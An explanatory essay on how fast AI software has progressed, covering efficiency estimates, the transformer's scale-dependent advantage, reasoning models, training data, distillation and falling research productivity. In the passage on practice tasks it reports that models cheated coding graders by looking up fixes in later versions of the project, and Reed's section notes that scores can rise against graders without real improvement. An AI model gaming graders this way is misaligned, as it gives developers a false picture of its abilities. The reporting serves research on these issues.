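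The falling cost of running models provides a partial check on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress in pre-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares that rate with how fast the cost of getting a fixed result from a trained model has fallen, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The two rates are close, but the second estimate relies on two benchmarks and a few open models.

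Ho also raised a reason to doubt the high figures. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, so a gain of 10× a year would make the newer model's software about a million times more efficient, but their designs don't look different enough for that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the idea of exponential efficiency gains altogether. It argues that many optimisations suit only a particular size of model or type of hardware. Engineers have to keep making new ones as the hardware and models change, but each set of gains is limited.

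### When good methods and big budgets go together

Ho and colleagues' formula also assumes that all developers have equally good software in any given year, which is clearly false. Whitfill (2025) explained in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use. The quality of the software therefore influences the size of the training run, and a formula that leaves out differences in quality will give a wrong estimate of the benefit of size.

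The error could go in either direction. If the most skilled developers also collect the most data, the formula attributes gains from skill to the extra data and understates software progress. But if developers with much better methods often beat their rivals without huge datasets, large datasets look less useful than they are, and the formula overstates software progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true gain of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and skill produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93%. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

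Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate greatly overstates the rate of software progress. The constant β determines how quickly a model's error falls as training data grow. Researchers who varied the amount of data while keeping the method fixed found a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The formula divides the improvement over time by β to get the rate of software progress, so a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, compute requirements would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and the yearly gain would be 12%.

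Whitfill presents this as a first pass. The two values of β could differ for other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. But Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". It applies to nearly every estimate based on models that companies happened to build. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the method and the compute themselves.

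### Testing old designs against new ones

Gundlach and colleagues tested the main changes in language models since 2012. They started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative. Each time, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

Most of the changes helped only a little. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving normalisation from after each block of calculations to before it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. AdamW, which adjusts the size of the training steps separately for each parameter, gave 1.67× over a simpler procedure. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text gave 1.44×. An improved version of the function inside each artificial neuron gave 1.17×, and different schedules for shrinking the training steps made a difference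 of less than 5%.

The combined gain was smaller than the separate gains suggest. Multiplying them, including the gain from replacing the type of network that came before the transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7×. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9× when they compared the complete old and new designs. For the changes made since the first transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×.

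They explain the shortfall with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested each old part in a modern car would therefore overestimate how much its replacement had improved the car. Researchers who multiply together the gains reported in separate papers make the same mistake.

Some other improvements were hard to test on small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from earlier work. They used 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 1.6× for better tokenizers and 3× for better data. That brought the total to about 76×. Ho and colleagues' rate implies 22,000× for the period, about 290 times as much.

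Another experiment found small gains from better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with published recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Changes to the models gave a gain of 3.7× over the six years, or 1.24× a year, while better data gave more. The series begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the gain from switching to transformers, the biggest change of the previous decade.

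### The transformer's growing advantage

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent innovations, whose benefits small experiments don't capture. The main candidate is the move to the transformer. Before 2017, the best language models were usually long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to store whatever it may need later in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can directly access any earlier token within its window of text.

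Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They fitted the compute scaling law to each design, assuming that no model could reduce the error below 1.9. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error fell faster as compute grew. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a fairly high level of error and 29 times as much at a lower level. Each tenfold increase in compute somewhat more than doubled the transformer's advantage.

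A transformer with most of its components reverted to their 2017 versions had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as a modern transformer's. The changes since 2017 therefore seem to give about the same modest gain at any scale.

The second scale-dependent change corrected the rule for sizing models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much training data. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. They called their model Chinchilla, so researchers call the change Chinchilla rebalancing. Kaplan and colleagues' rule was wrong partly because they used small models and did not count all the parameters.

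The two rules give similar results in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but following the wrong one wastes more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to the right one. It gives 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and about 18× at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Extrapolating all of this to 2023 gives the following breakdown:

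| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The last factor is small because Gundlach and colleagues reduced it to allow for the overlap they had found between improvements. An earlier version of their paper extrapolated to larger training runs and gave a total above 20,000×, which some summaries still quote. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times the new total. Better data and tokenizers could explain the difference, as could many small inventions that nobody has tested.

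Two changes thus account for 88% of the gain, and their value depends on the size of the training run. A developer whose training runs stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps 20× from all the algorithmic changes since 2012 combined. Moore's law alone provides about 32× in ten years. Most of the measured software progress in this period therefore needed both an invention and much more spending, so it makes little sense to credit either one alone.

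Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer contributed the equivalent of almost two years of ordinary progress and Chinchilla 8 to 16 months, but warned that their method could not measure individual changes reliably. Their test for a change in the pace of progress fits the newer account better, because the difference was pronounced only when they divided the data at the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

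### Progress compared with what

If the value of a method depends on scale, the rate of software progress depends on which older method it is compared with. For example, a developer might train a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with about four times as much compute, without changing the design. The models' efficiency would rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap between the two designs widens as compute grows. It would not rise relative to plain transformers, because the models would always be twice as efficient as those.

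Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence. Both figures are correct, but only the second is useful to a developer who already uses transformers and wants to know whether its methods are getting better.

The 0% figure depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts always doubles efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. If these studies are right, the imaginary developer's models would improve relative to plain transformers, and the 0% figure would be wrong. But the main argument would be stronger, because the gain from another important invention would depend on scale.

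Compute efficiency also misses part of what better designs achieve. Large networks are difficult to train because training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long to be practical. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of research on model design was to solve such problems, which made larger runs possible. Their experiments, like most others, would capture almost none of this benefit, because small models seldom run into these problems.

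### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest experiments behind the 3,360× estimate used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the estimate applies to models trained with about 100,000 times as much compute. Across that gap, small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the total. Gundlach and colleagues tested the estimate's sensitivity by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they also varied the small-scale results, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

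The size of the total is therefore very uncertain. The finding that two changes account for most of it is more reliable, because it held in every version of this test. But they all assume that the same power laws apply across the whole range, and nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and few have made a similar effort for LSTMs. With better settings, large LSTMs might fall behind more slowly. Similarly, plain stochastic gradient descent, the training procedure that AdamW replaced, long seemed much worse for transformers, until a recent study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

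The 3.7× figure for Chinchilla rebalancing is what a developer would have gained by switching from the earlier sizing rule to Chinchilla's. Nobody knows which rule many developers were following, and some never used the earlier one. The study also stops in 2023 and measures only pre-training.

Even with these weaknesses, the work changes how the earlier estimates should be read. A gain of several times a year may accurately describe what developers achieved while their budgets were growing, but it doesn't show that they would have achieved the same gain on constant budgets.

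However, scale dependence does not explain the faster rise in capability scores since 2024. If a method's advantage grows as a power of compute, and compute grows at a steady rate, the yearly gain from the method is also steady. The transformer could therefore keep producing gains for many years after 2017 without making progress accelerate again.

### How reasoning models changed the pace

Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the acceleration in 2024, since they follow the steeper trend. OpenAI probably built o1, the best known of the first reasoning models, from GPT-4o. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI trained it on examples of written-out reasoning and then used reinforcement learning.

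In a typical version of this training, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code, and writes out its working each time. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Over many problems, the model learns methods that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that isn't working. It also learns to work for longer before answering.

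To estimate the gain from this, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's ordinary models. It estimated that such a model would have needed about nine times as much compute as GPT-4o to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Yet the extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

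About half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from training and half from letting the model write more before answering, so each contributed a factor of roughly 3. Epoch AI could separate the two because users can switch extended thinking on or off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With extended thinking on, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which makes it expensive to use. An estimate that counts only training compute treats the gain from extended thinking as purely a gain in efficiency, when part of the cost has moved from the developer's training run to every later use of the model.

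The tenfold figure is rough because it depends on Epoch AI's guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and it varies widely between tests. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI's testers saw little benefit in personal writing. The gains were largest in mathematics and similar subjects where answers are easy to check.

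This kind of training may depend on scale. A model that solves a problem once in five attempts will produce about four successes to learn from in 20 attempts, while one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will learn almost nothing. Forethought notes that small models trained in this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, though nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. If so, the earlier growth in spending produced the first models on which the new method would work, though it did not cause the acceleration by itself.

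The timing still needs explaining, because fitted trends bend several months before o1 came out in September 2024. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a blogger repeatedly removed a random fifth of METR's data and refitted the bend each time. The median date was late April 2024, and 95% of the dates fell before the middle of May. The apparent precision could be misleading, because none of these fits allowed for a jump in the trend, and ignoring a jump can make a bend appear too early.

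Developers may also have begun using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before releasing anything called a reasoning model. Readers of the same post pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which was unusually good at software engineering for its time. The idea is a guess based on that model's performance, but it would explain why some ordinary models were already on the faster trend.

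### Whether the gain was a one-off

A single tenfold gain would raise capability scores once without changing their growth rate. The figures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a rough estimate of how much of the acceleration it could explain. On that paper's scale, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability. The best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, a difference of about 0.34 units a year. One tenfold gain would account for about 14 months of this extra improvement, or between 10 and 16 months depending on which of Meta's model families is used to estimate the 0.168 coefficient. The faster pace has lasted for more than two and a half years, so developers must have found further gains.

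The most likely source is more reinforcement learning, which at first took little extra compute to increase because developers had used so little of it. If pre-training a model uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 101 to 110 units, or 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100, more than five times the previous total. After the first two increases, a developer can't expand reinforcement learning much faster than its total compute budget grows.

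OpenAI's choices show how attractive the early steps were. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than the unusually large GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still more capable.

Several people therefore expect the acceleration to fade. Matheus Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, argued that laboratories had been rapidly expanding methods that are expensive to scale, but from a very low starting point. He added that AI's help with research is unlikely to have caused the acceleration, which began at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have sped up researchers' work. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to the older pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. It calculated that two years of faster growth would still leave time horizons about ten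 times longer than the old trend would have, equal to about two extra years of progress.

The same post mentions Toby Ord's view that letting models think for longer has contributed more to recent progress than better training. That gain would also be hard to repeat, because each increase in thinking time makes every answer more expensive. Whether the gains came from training or from longer thinking, progress would speed up while developers expanded the new method and slow down once it had become a normal part of the budget.

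The evidence for a slowdown is mixed so far. One reader of that post suggested that METR's 80% horizon may already have returned to its earlier slope. But Epoch AI's index was still rising along the faster line in November 2026, well into the period when the slowdown was expected to begin. Other improvements may have kept the index rising at the same rate even if further increases in reinforcement learning added less. OpenAI's pre-training, for example, began to improve quickly again around the start of 2026.

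## What better training data contributed

Developers have changed what models learn from as well as how they learn, most simply by using more text. GPT-2 learned mostly from a collection of about 9 billion tokens, while leading models now train on tens or hundreds of trillions. In the accounting identity, this growth counts mostly as compute, because training compute is proportional to the number of tokens.

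Developers can also improve their training text by discarding spam, duplicates and badly copied web pages. Or they can have new material made, such as worked answers from experts, practice tasks that a computer can mark, and text written by other models. Better data can raise capability without a bigger training run, so it counts as software progress.

### The case that data did most of the work

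In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Forecasters label as "algorithmic" any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, including gains from better data.

Millidge's next premise is that few recent algorithmic changes have had large effects. The biggest was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and it worked only once models had learned enough from their training data to solve some of the problems already. Other changes, such as a new training procedure called Muon and better ways to divide work within mixture-of-experts models, brought much smaller gains.

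Millidge then compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. AI companies also spend heavily on specialist data. Millidge concludes that data explain most of the difference in performance.

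Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, so some of the gain in this comparison must come from the extra compute. Millidge also argued from experience rather than detailed measurements. Epoch AI considers synthetic data the strongest part of the case for better data, but doubts that it explains all of the measured progress, since some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress. It still finds better data a more convincing explanation than scale-dependent innovations for the gains in the year to early 2026, because capabilities rose while training compute grew little.

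If Millidge is right, part of the measured progress comes from training models on material that resembles the tests. Llama 2 could probably beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill that nobody tests. The steady trend on WeirdML, whose conditions developers probably had not trained for, fits this explanation.

### Old models on new data

As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han ran nearly this test in September 2026, combining their yearly model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with a public dataset from each of those years. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

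Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, varying model size at each budget to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because prediction error would favor models whose training data resembled the text being predicted. For each newer recipe or dataset, they found the smallest budget at which it matched the score of the 2019 version.

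| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Dataset | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

The gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

The separate gains multiply to about 44×, but the measured gain from changing both was only a third of that. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to model designs. Patel and Han nevertheless consider the two kinds of improvement mostly independent. Across all 49 combinations, adding one number for the recipe to one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. That result concerns test points rather than compute. Each combination was also trained only once, so noise could account for some of the discrepancy.

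The choice of tests also affected the results. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Such material probably helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and the datasets might well have ranked differently on a programming test.

The larger uncertainty is scale, because Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the biggest of these runs. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, whereas a large one can absorb both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a developer who has to repeat it dozens of times may end up with a worse model than one who kept a larger, messier collection. The shortage is worse for leading models because companies train them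 on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to make the finished models small and cheap to run. Some improvements to model design also help only in large runs. Together, these points suggest that the experiment overstates the share due to data in frontier models.

But it also leaves out expert answers, synthetic text and practice tasks, which may be the most valuable data companies now have. It covers only pre-training, so it explains little of the acceleration in 2024, which came mostly from work done after pre-training.

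### Practice tasks

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the experiment with Han.) If so, 18 months of improvement came from post-training. Reinforcement learning on this scale needs a steady supply of problems, and there was no equivalent of the internet to collect them from.

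Barber and Denain, drawing on accounts from 18 people in the industry, report that developers buy tasks and environments. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, usually a program that scores the result. An environment is the setting the model acts in, such as a copy of a holiday-rental website where it has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates.

Many of the coding tasks come from programmers' own records. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated method that starts with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. It keeps a change only if at least one of the project's automatic tests fails before the change and all such tests pass afterwards. The model then gets the unrepaired code and has to make the tests pass. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remain, or about 5%. A second method produces more tasks by having a language model insert bugs into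 working code.

A usable task has to be hard but not impossible, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. The grading also has to be hard to cheat. In some coding tasks, models looked up the answer in later versions of the project, where a programmer had already fixed the bug. Preventing this takes many rounds of checking, and interviewees said that maintaining quality while making more tasks was the main obstacle to growth.

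### The data industry

A task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025.

The production of training data has moved from cheap labelling towards professional expertise, as Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. A manager at the data company Scale AI said reinforcement learning made up over half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before (Kantrowitz, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026).

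Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to teach and test AI models. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to these contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, double its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

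Even if Mercor earned no more in the second half of the year than in the first, its revenue for the year would be 3.4 times that of 2025. That would fit Millidge's guess that spending on data grows about as fast as spending on compute, but Mercor's growth alone can't confirm it. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, then lost many of its customers to rivals after Meta bought a large minority stake in it.

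Spending on outside data is still small compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic alone spent on compute in one quarter. Forethought warns that suppliers' revenue overstates what AI companies pay for expert knowledge, because it includes the suppliers' margins, less skilled work and sales to other customers. But it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own data teams.

### Distillation

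Developers can also get training data from a stronger model. In distillation, this model (the teacher) answers many questions or continues many passages of text, and a weaker model (the student) trains on the results. The student needs much less compute than the teacher did because it learns from clean, consistent examples of what it is supposed to do.

Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, but it required a trained BERT first, so the two together took 103% of BERT's compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training run would make it seem that software had become about 33 times more efficient.

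A teacher model can have many students, so the compute used to train it can be divided among them. If ten students that each took as little compute to train as DistilBERT shared BERT's training compute equally, each would account for 13% of BERT's compute, a gain of just under eightfold. This saves compute for developers who use the students, but it does not help anyone build a better teacher, because distillation mostly passes on abilities that some model already has.

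Distillation therefore exaggerates software progress most when researchers track how little computing power is needed to match an old score. Some researchers have tried to exclude distilled models, but companies seldom disclose everything that went into a model. Estimates for the best models are less likely to be distorted, but they still can be. Epoch AI, for example, thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from the larger GPT-4.5.

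Dwarkesh Patel takes distillation as further evidence that data drive progress. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points out that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on answers collected through a model's public interface without learning its developer's training tricks. If the tricks mattered most, he argues, catching up would be harder.

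The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because laboratories also learn from published research and can buy data directly. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of training data to Chinese laboratories.

### Ideas, labour and compute

Training data are an unusual cause of AI progress because developers produce them from its other causes, such as ideas and spending. Filtering methods are ideas that researchers test by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing the results. Once they find the best filter, other developers can copy it almost for free. Expert answers require paid human labour, and ten times as many usually cost about ten times as much.

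Generating training data takes compute. Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as turning compute into data, since developers use compute to run many attempts and find the few worth learning from. Even when people write the tasks, compute can be the larger expense. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. If writing a task costs $200 to $2,000, compute makes up 55% to 92% of the combined cost.

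The accounting identity therefore counts some spending as software progress. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute uses 20 to generate data and 80 for the training run, and the new data make each training operation twice as useful. Software appears to have improved 2× if we count only the compute used in the run. But the run is equivalent to 160 units of training on ordinary data, and the developer could have done 100 units of that training with the same total compute, so the true advantage is 1.6×.

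Nobody outside the companies knows how large this effect is. The news site Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites guesses that about 20% of compute goes into generating data. OpenAI's projected budget for research compute in 2026 is around $19 billion, and a fifth of that would be nearly $4 billion, more than any data supplier's annual revenue.

### Whether data will limit progress

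Filtering can't improve a fixed stock of text forever. Most of the datasets Patel and Han used are selections from the same web archive, and Forethought accepts that shortages of good text already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs.

Developers would need less data if models learned more from each example, as people evidently do. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, up to a million times fewer than a leading model. Larger models do learn more from each token, but the scaling law limits how much this can help. When a developer divides compute well between parameters (N) and data (D), the law's terms A / N^α and B / D^β are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would remove the first term, so the second could double without raising the loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 2^(1/β), about 7 to 12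 for published values of β between 0.37 and 0.28, so matching people would take a different way of learning.

Forethought examined whether a lack of data would stop a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve software faster and faster without many more chips. It concluded that a lack of data would slow this process but not prevent it from accelerating. The process would not need ever more text, because experiments can reuse the same data, but it would lose two advantages that developers have today.

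Developers can now improve their training data by filtering for the best human work or paying specialists to produce more. Once models surpass the specialists, the models will have to create better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about each one at great length. Models also learn about current methods, such as transformers, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs written by people. Nothing comparable will exist for a method that an AI has just invented. Forethought calls the resources needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

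Forethought argues that both problems would slow every step by about the same factor. If the first step would have taken four months and the next one month, they might instead take six months and six weeks, and progress would still accelerate. This depends on the factor staying roughly constant. If the first step took 1.5 times as long but the second took seven times as long, for instance because the systems' work became harder to check, the second step would take seven months, longer than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. It also says that data quality has already been approaching the level of top specialists in many areas. If software progress in those areas has not slowed, which Forethought considers plausible, passing that level probably has little effect.

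Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the expectation that automated AI research will soon produce systems that excel at everything. He argues that the data needed for most tasks do not exist. The internet has plenty of writing about running a company but almost no record of the steps involved, whereas in programming the text is the work itself. Even a model that learned a thousand times more from each example would learn nothing where there are no examples. Simulations would not fill the gap, because a simulator can't reproduce customer reactions that nobody has observed.

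Reed also doubts that an isolated AI could tell whether it was improving. He cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. A system trained only against such graders could raise its score without getting much better at the work.

Forethought replies by distinguishing a trained network from a learning method. DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. If automated researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as people do, it could learn ordinary jobs from modest amounts of real experience. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of that experience.

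Reed told Transformer that even a large recording effort would take months to produce enough data, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI laboratories, says that experts are already scarce and that rushing leads to "slop". His firm profits from that scarcity, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also described quality as the main constraint.

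The dispute is over whether AI could invent a much more efficient way to learn using mostly digital tasks. If better data produced most of the measured gains in software, as Millidge argues, then those gains are weak evidence that learning methods themselves will improve quickly, and they give Forethought's case little support. Forethought acknowledges that forecasts based on them may be too aggressive. But Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, points out that automated researchers could speed up work on data too, since much of it is trying different datasets and measuring the results.

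Views differ less about the nearer future. Forethought itself thinks a lack of data could significantly delay automating AI research, because programming data are abundant but records of good scientific judgement are rare. The delay would depend on how well skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over from one kind of task to another. If they carry over poorly, developers will have to build practice tasks for most of what AI researchers do.

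## What human ingenuity means and how to test for it

People designed the chips, invented the transformer and worked out how to filter the training text. In that sense, human ingenuity lies behind every factor in effective compute. But people also came up with the ideas in the slower decades before 2010, so ingenuity in this sense can't explain why progress later sped up.

Some people make a stronger claim, that a few ideas were so hard to replace that the field would have waited years for them without their inventors. That would help explain when progress came. A single discovery can set off a speed-up, as reinforcement learning on checkable problems probably did in 2024, even if researchers in general have not become better at making discoveries. Ingenuity itself has increased only if each researcher adds more to the pace of progress than before. If inventions increased only because companies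 hired more researchers, the cause was the extra hiring, which depends largely on money.

### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separated the number of inventors from their inventiveness with a short equation:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in whatever researchers are trying to improve. Research effort is research spending divided by a researcher's wage, which gives the number of researchers the budget could hire if all of it went to wages. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort, and it has to be calculated this way because nobody can observe it directly.

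Their best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year, while research effort rose more than 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth was steady, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or by half about every ten years. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, the 2014 workforce would have doubled the number of transistors every six weeks.

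The economist Matt Clancy collects similar findings from other fields in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. Research effort on corn and soybeans rose 6-fold or more than 20-fold, depending on what counts as relevant research, but yields grew no faster. In a 2020 master's thesis on machine learning, Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the authors who published on each topic, and progress by tracking scores on standard tests. Effort in computer vision had grown about tenfold, but progress had not visibly sped up. There are exceptions, such as cotton and wheat, whose yields kept growing for long periods without extra research.

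Research can be a good investment even when its productivity is falling. The transistor count doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with roughly five doublings of the transistor count.

The fall in research productivity also does not show that people became less inventive. Research productivity depends on both how good researchers are at finding ideas and how hard the remaining ideas are to find. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that both have risen, and that growth depends on the balance between them. The fall shows only that inventiveness did not keep up with the difficulty of finding ideas, but that is enough to rule out greater inventiveness as the reason Moore's law kept going.

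### Objections to the measure

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) objects that the result depends on what counts as an idea. If an idea is defined as a fixed percentage increase in the number of transistors, research productivity fell 18-fold. If it is defined as a fixed number of added transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips in 2014 were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year as in 1971. The paper also found that Bloom and colleagues used percentage gains for chips but absolute gains, in years of life saved, for medicine.

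Clancy illustrates the point with a cook who invents one new recipe a year. That expands a collection of ten recipes by 10% but a collection of 100 by only 1%, even though the cook is no less inventive.

This is a good objection to the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find", but it matters less for explaining acceleration, which is by definition a rise in the percentage growth rate. Guzey and colleagues accept that the definition of an idea is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim had always been about exponential growth.

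Measuring effort is harder. Dividing spending by wages adjusts for talent only if better researchers earn proportionally more, and they often don't. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, about 1.2 times the average for men with a four-year degree. Guzey and colleagues imagine an industry in which ten geniuses have all the ideas. They leave for Google and are replaced by 1,000 ordinary researchers, each paid a fifth as much. The industry's wage bill would rise 20-fold, and so would its measured effort, even if the new staff produced no more than the old.

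Guzey and colleagues also show how a few adjustments could erase the 18-fold rise. Bloom and colleagues' narrower count, which leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors, gives an 8-fold rise. If half of the remaining work went into other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise would be 4-fold. If the average researcher's output also fell fourfold as talent moved to software, there would be no rise left.

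Only the first of those adjustments rests on data, and Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the effort needed stayed constant. In a similar check, Clancy finds that productivity fell unless the share of semiconductor research aimed at packing in more transistors dropped from 100% to about 5%. The figure of 18 is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would reverse the conclusion that productivity fell.

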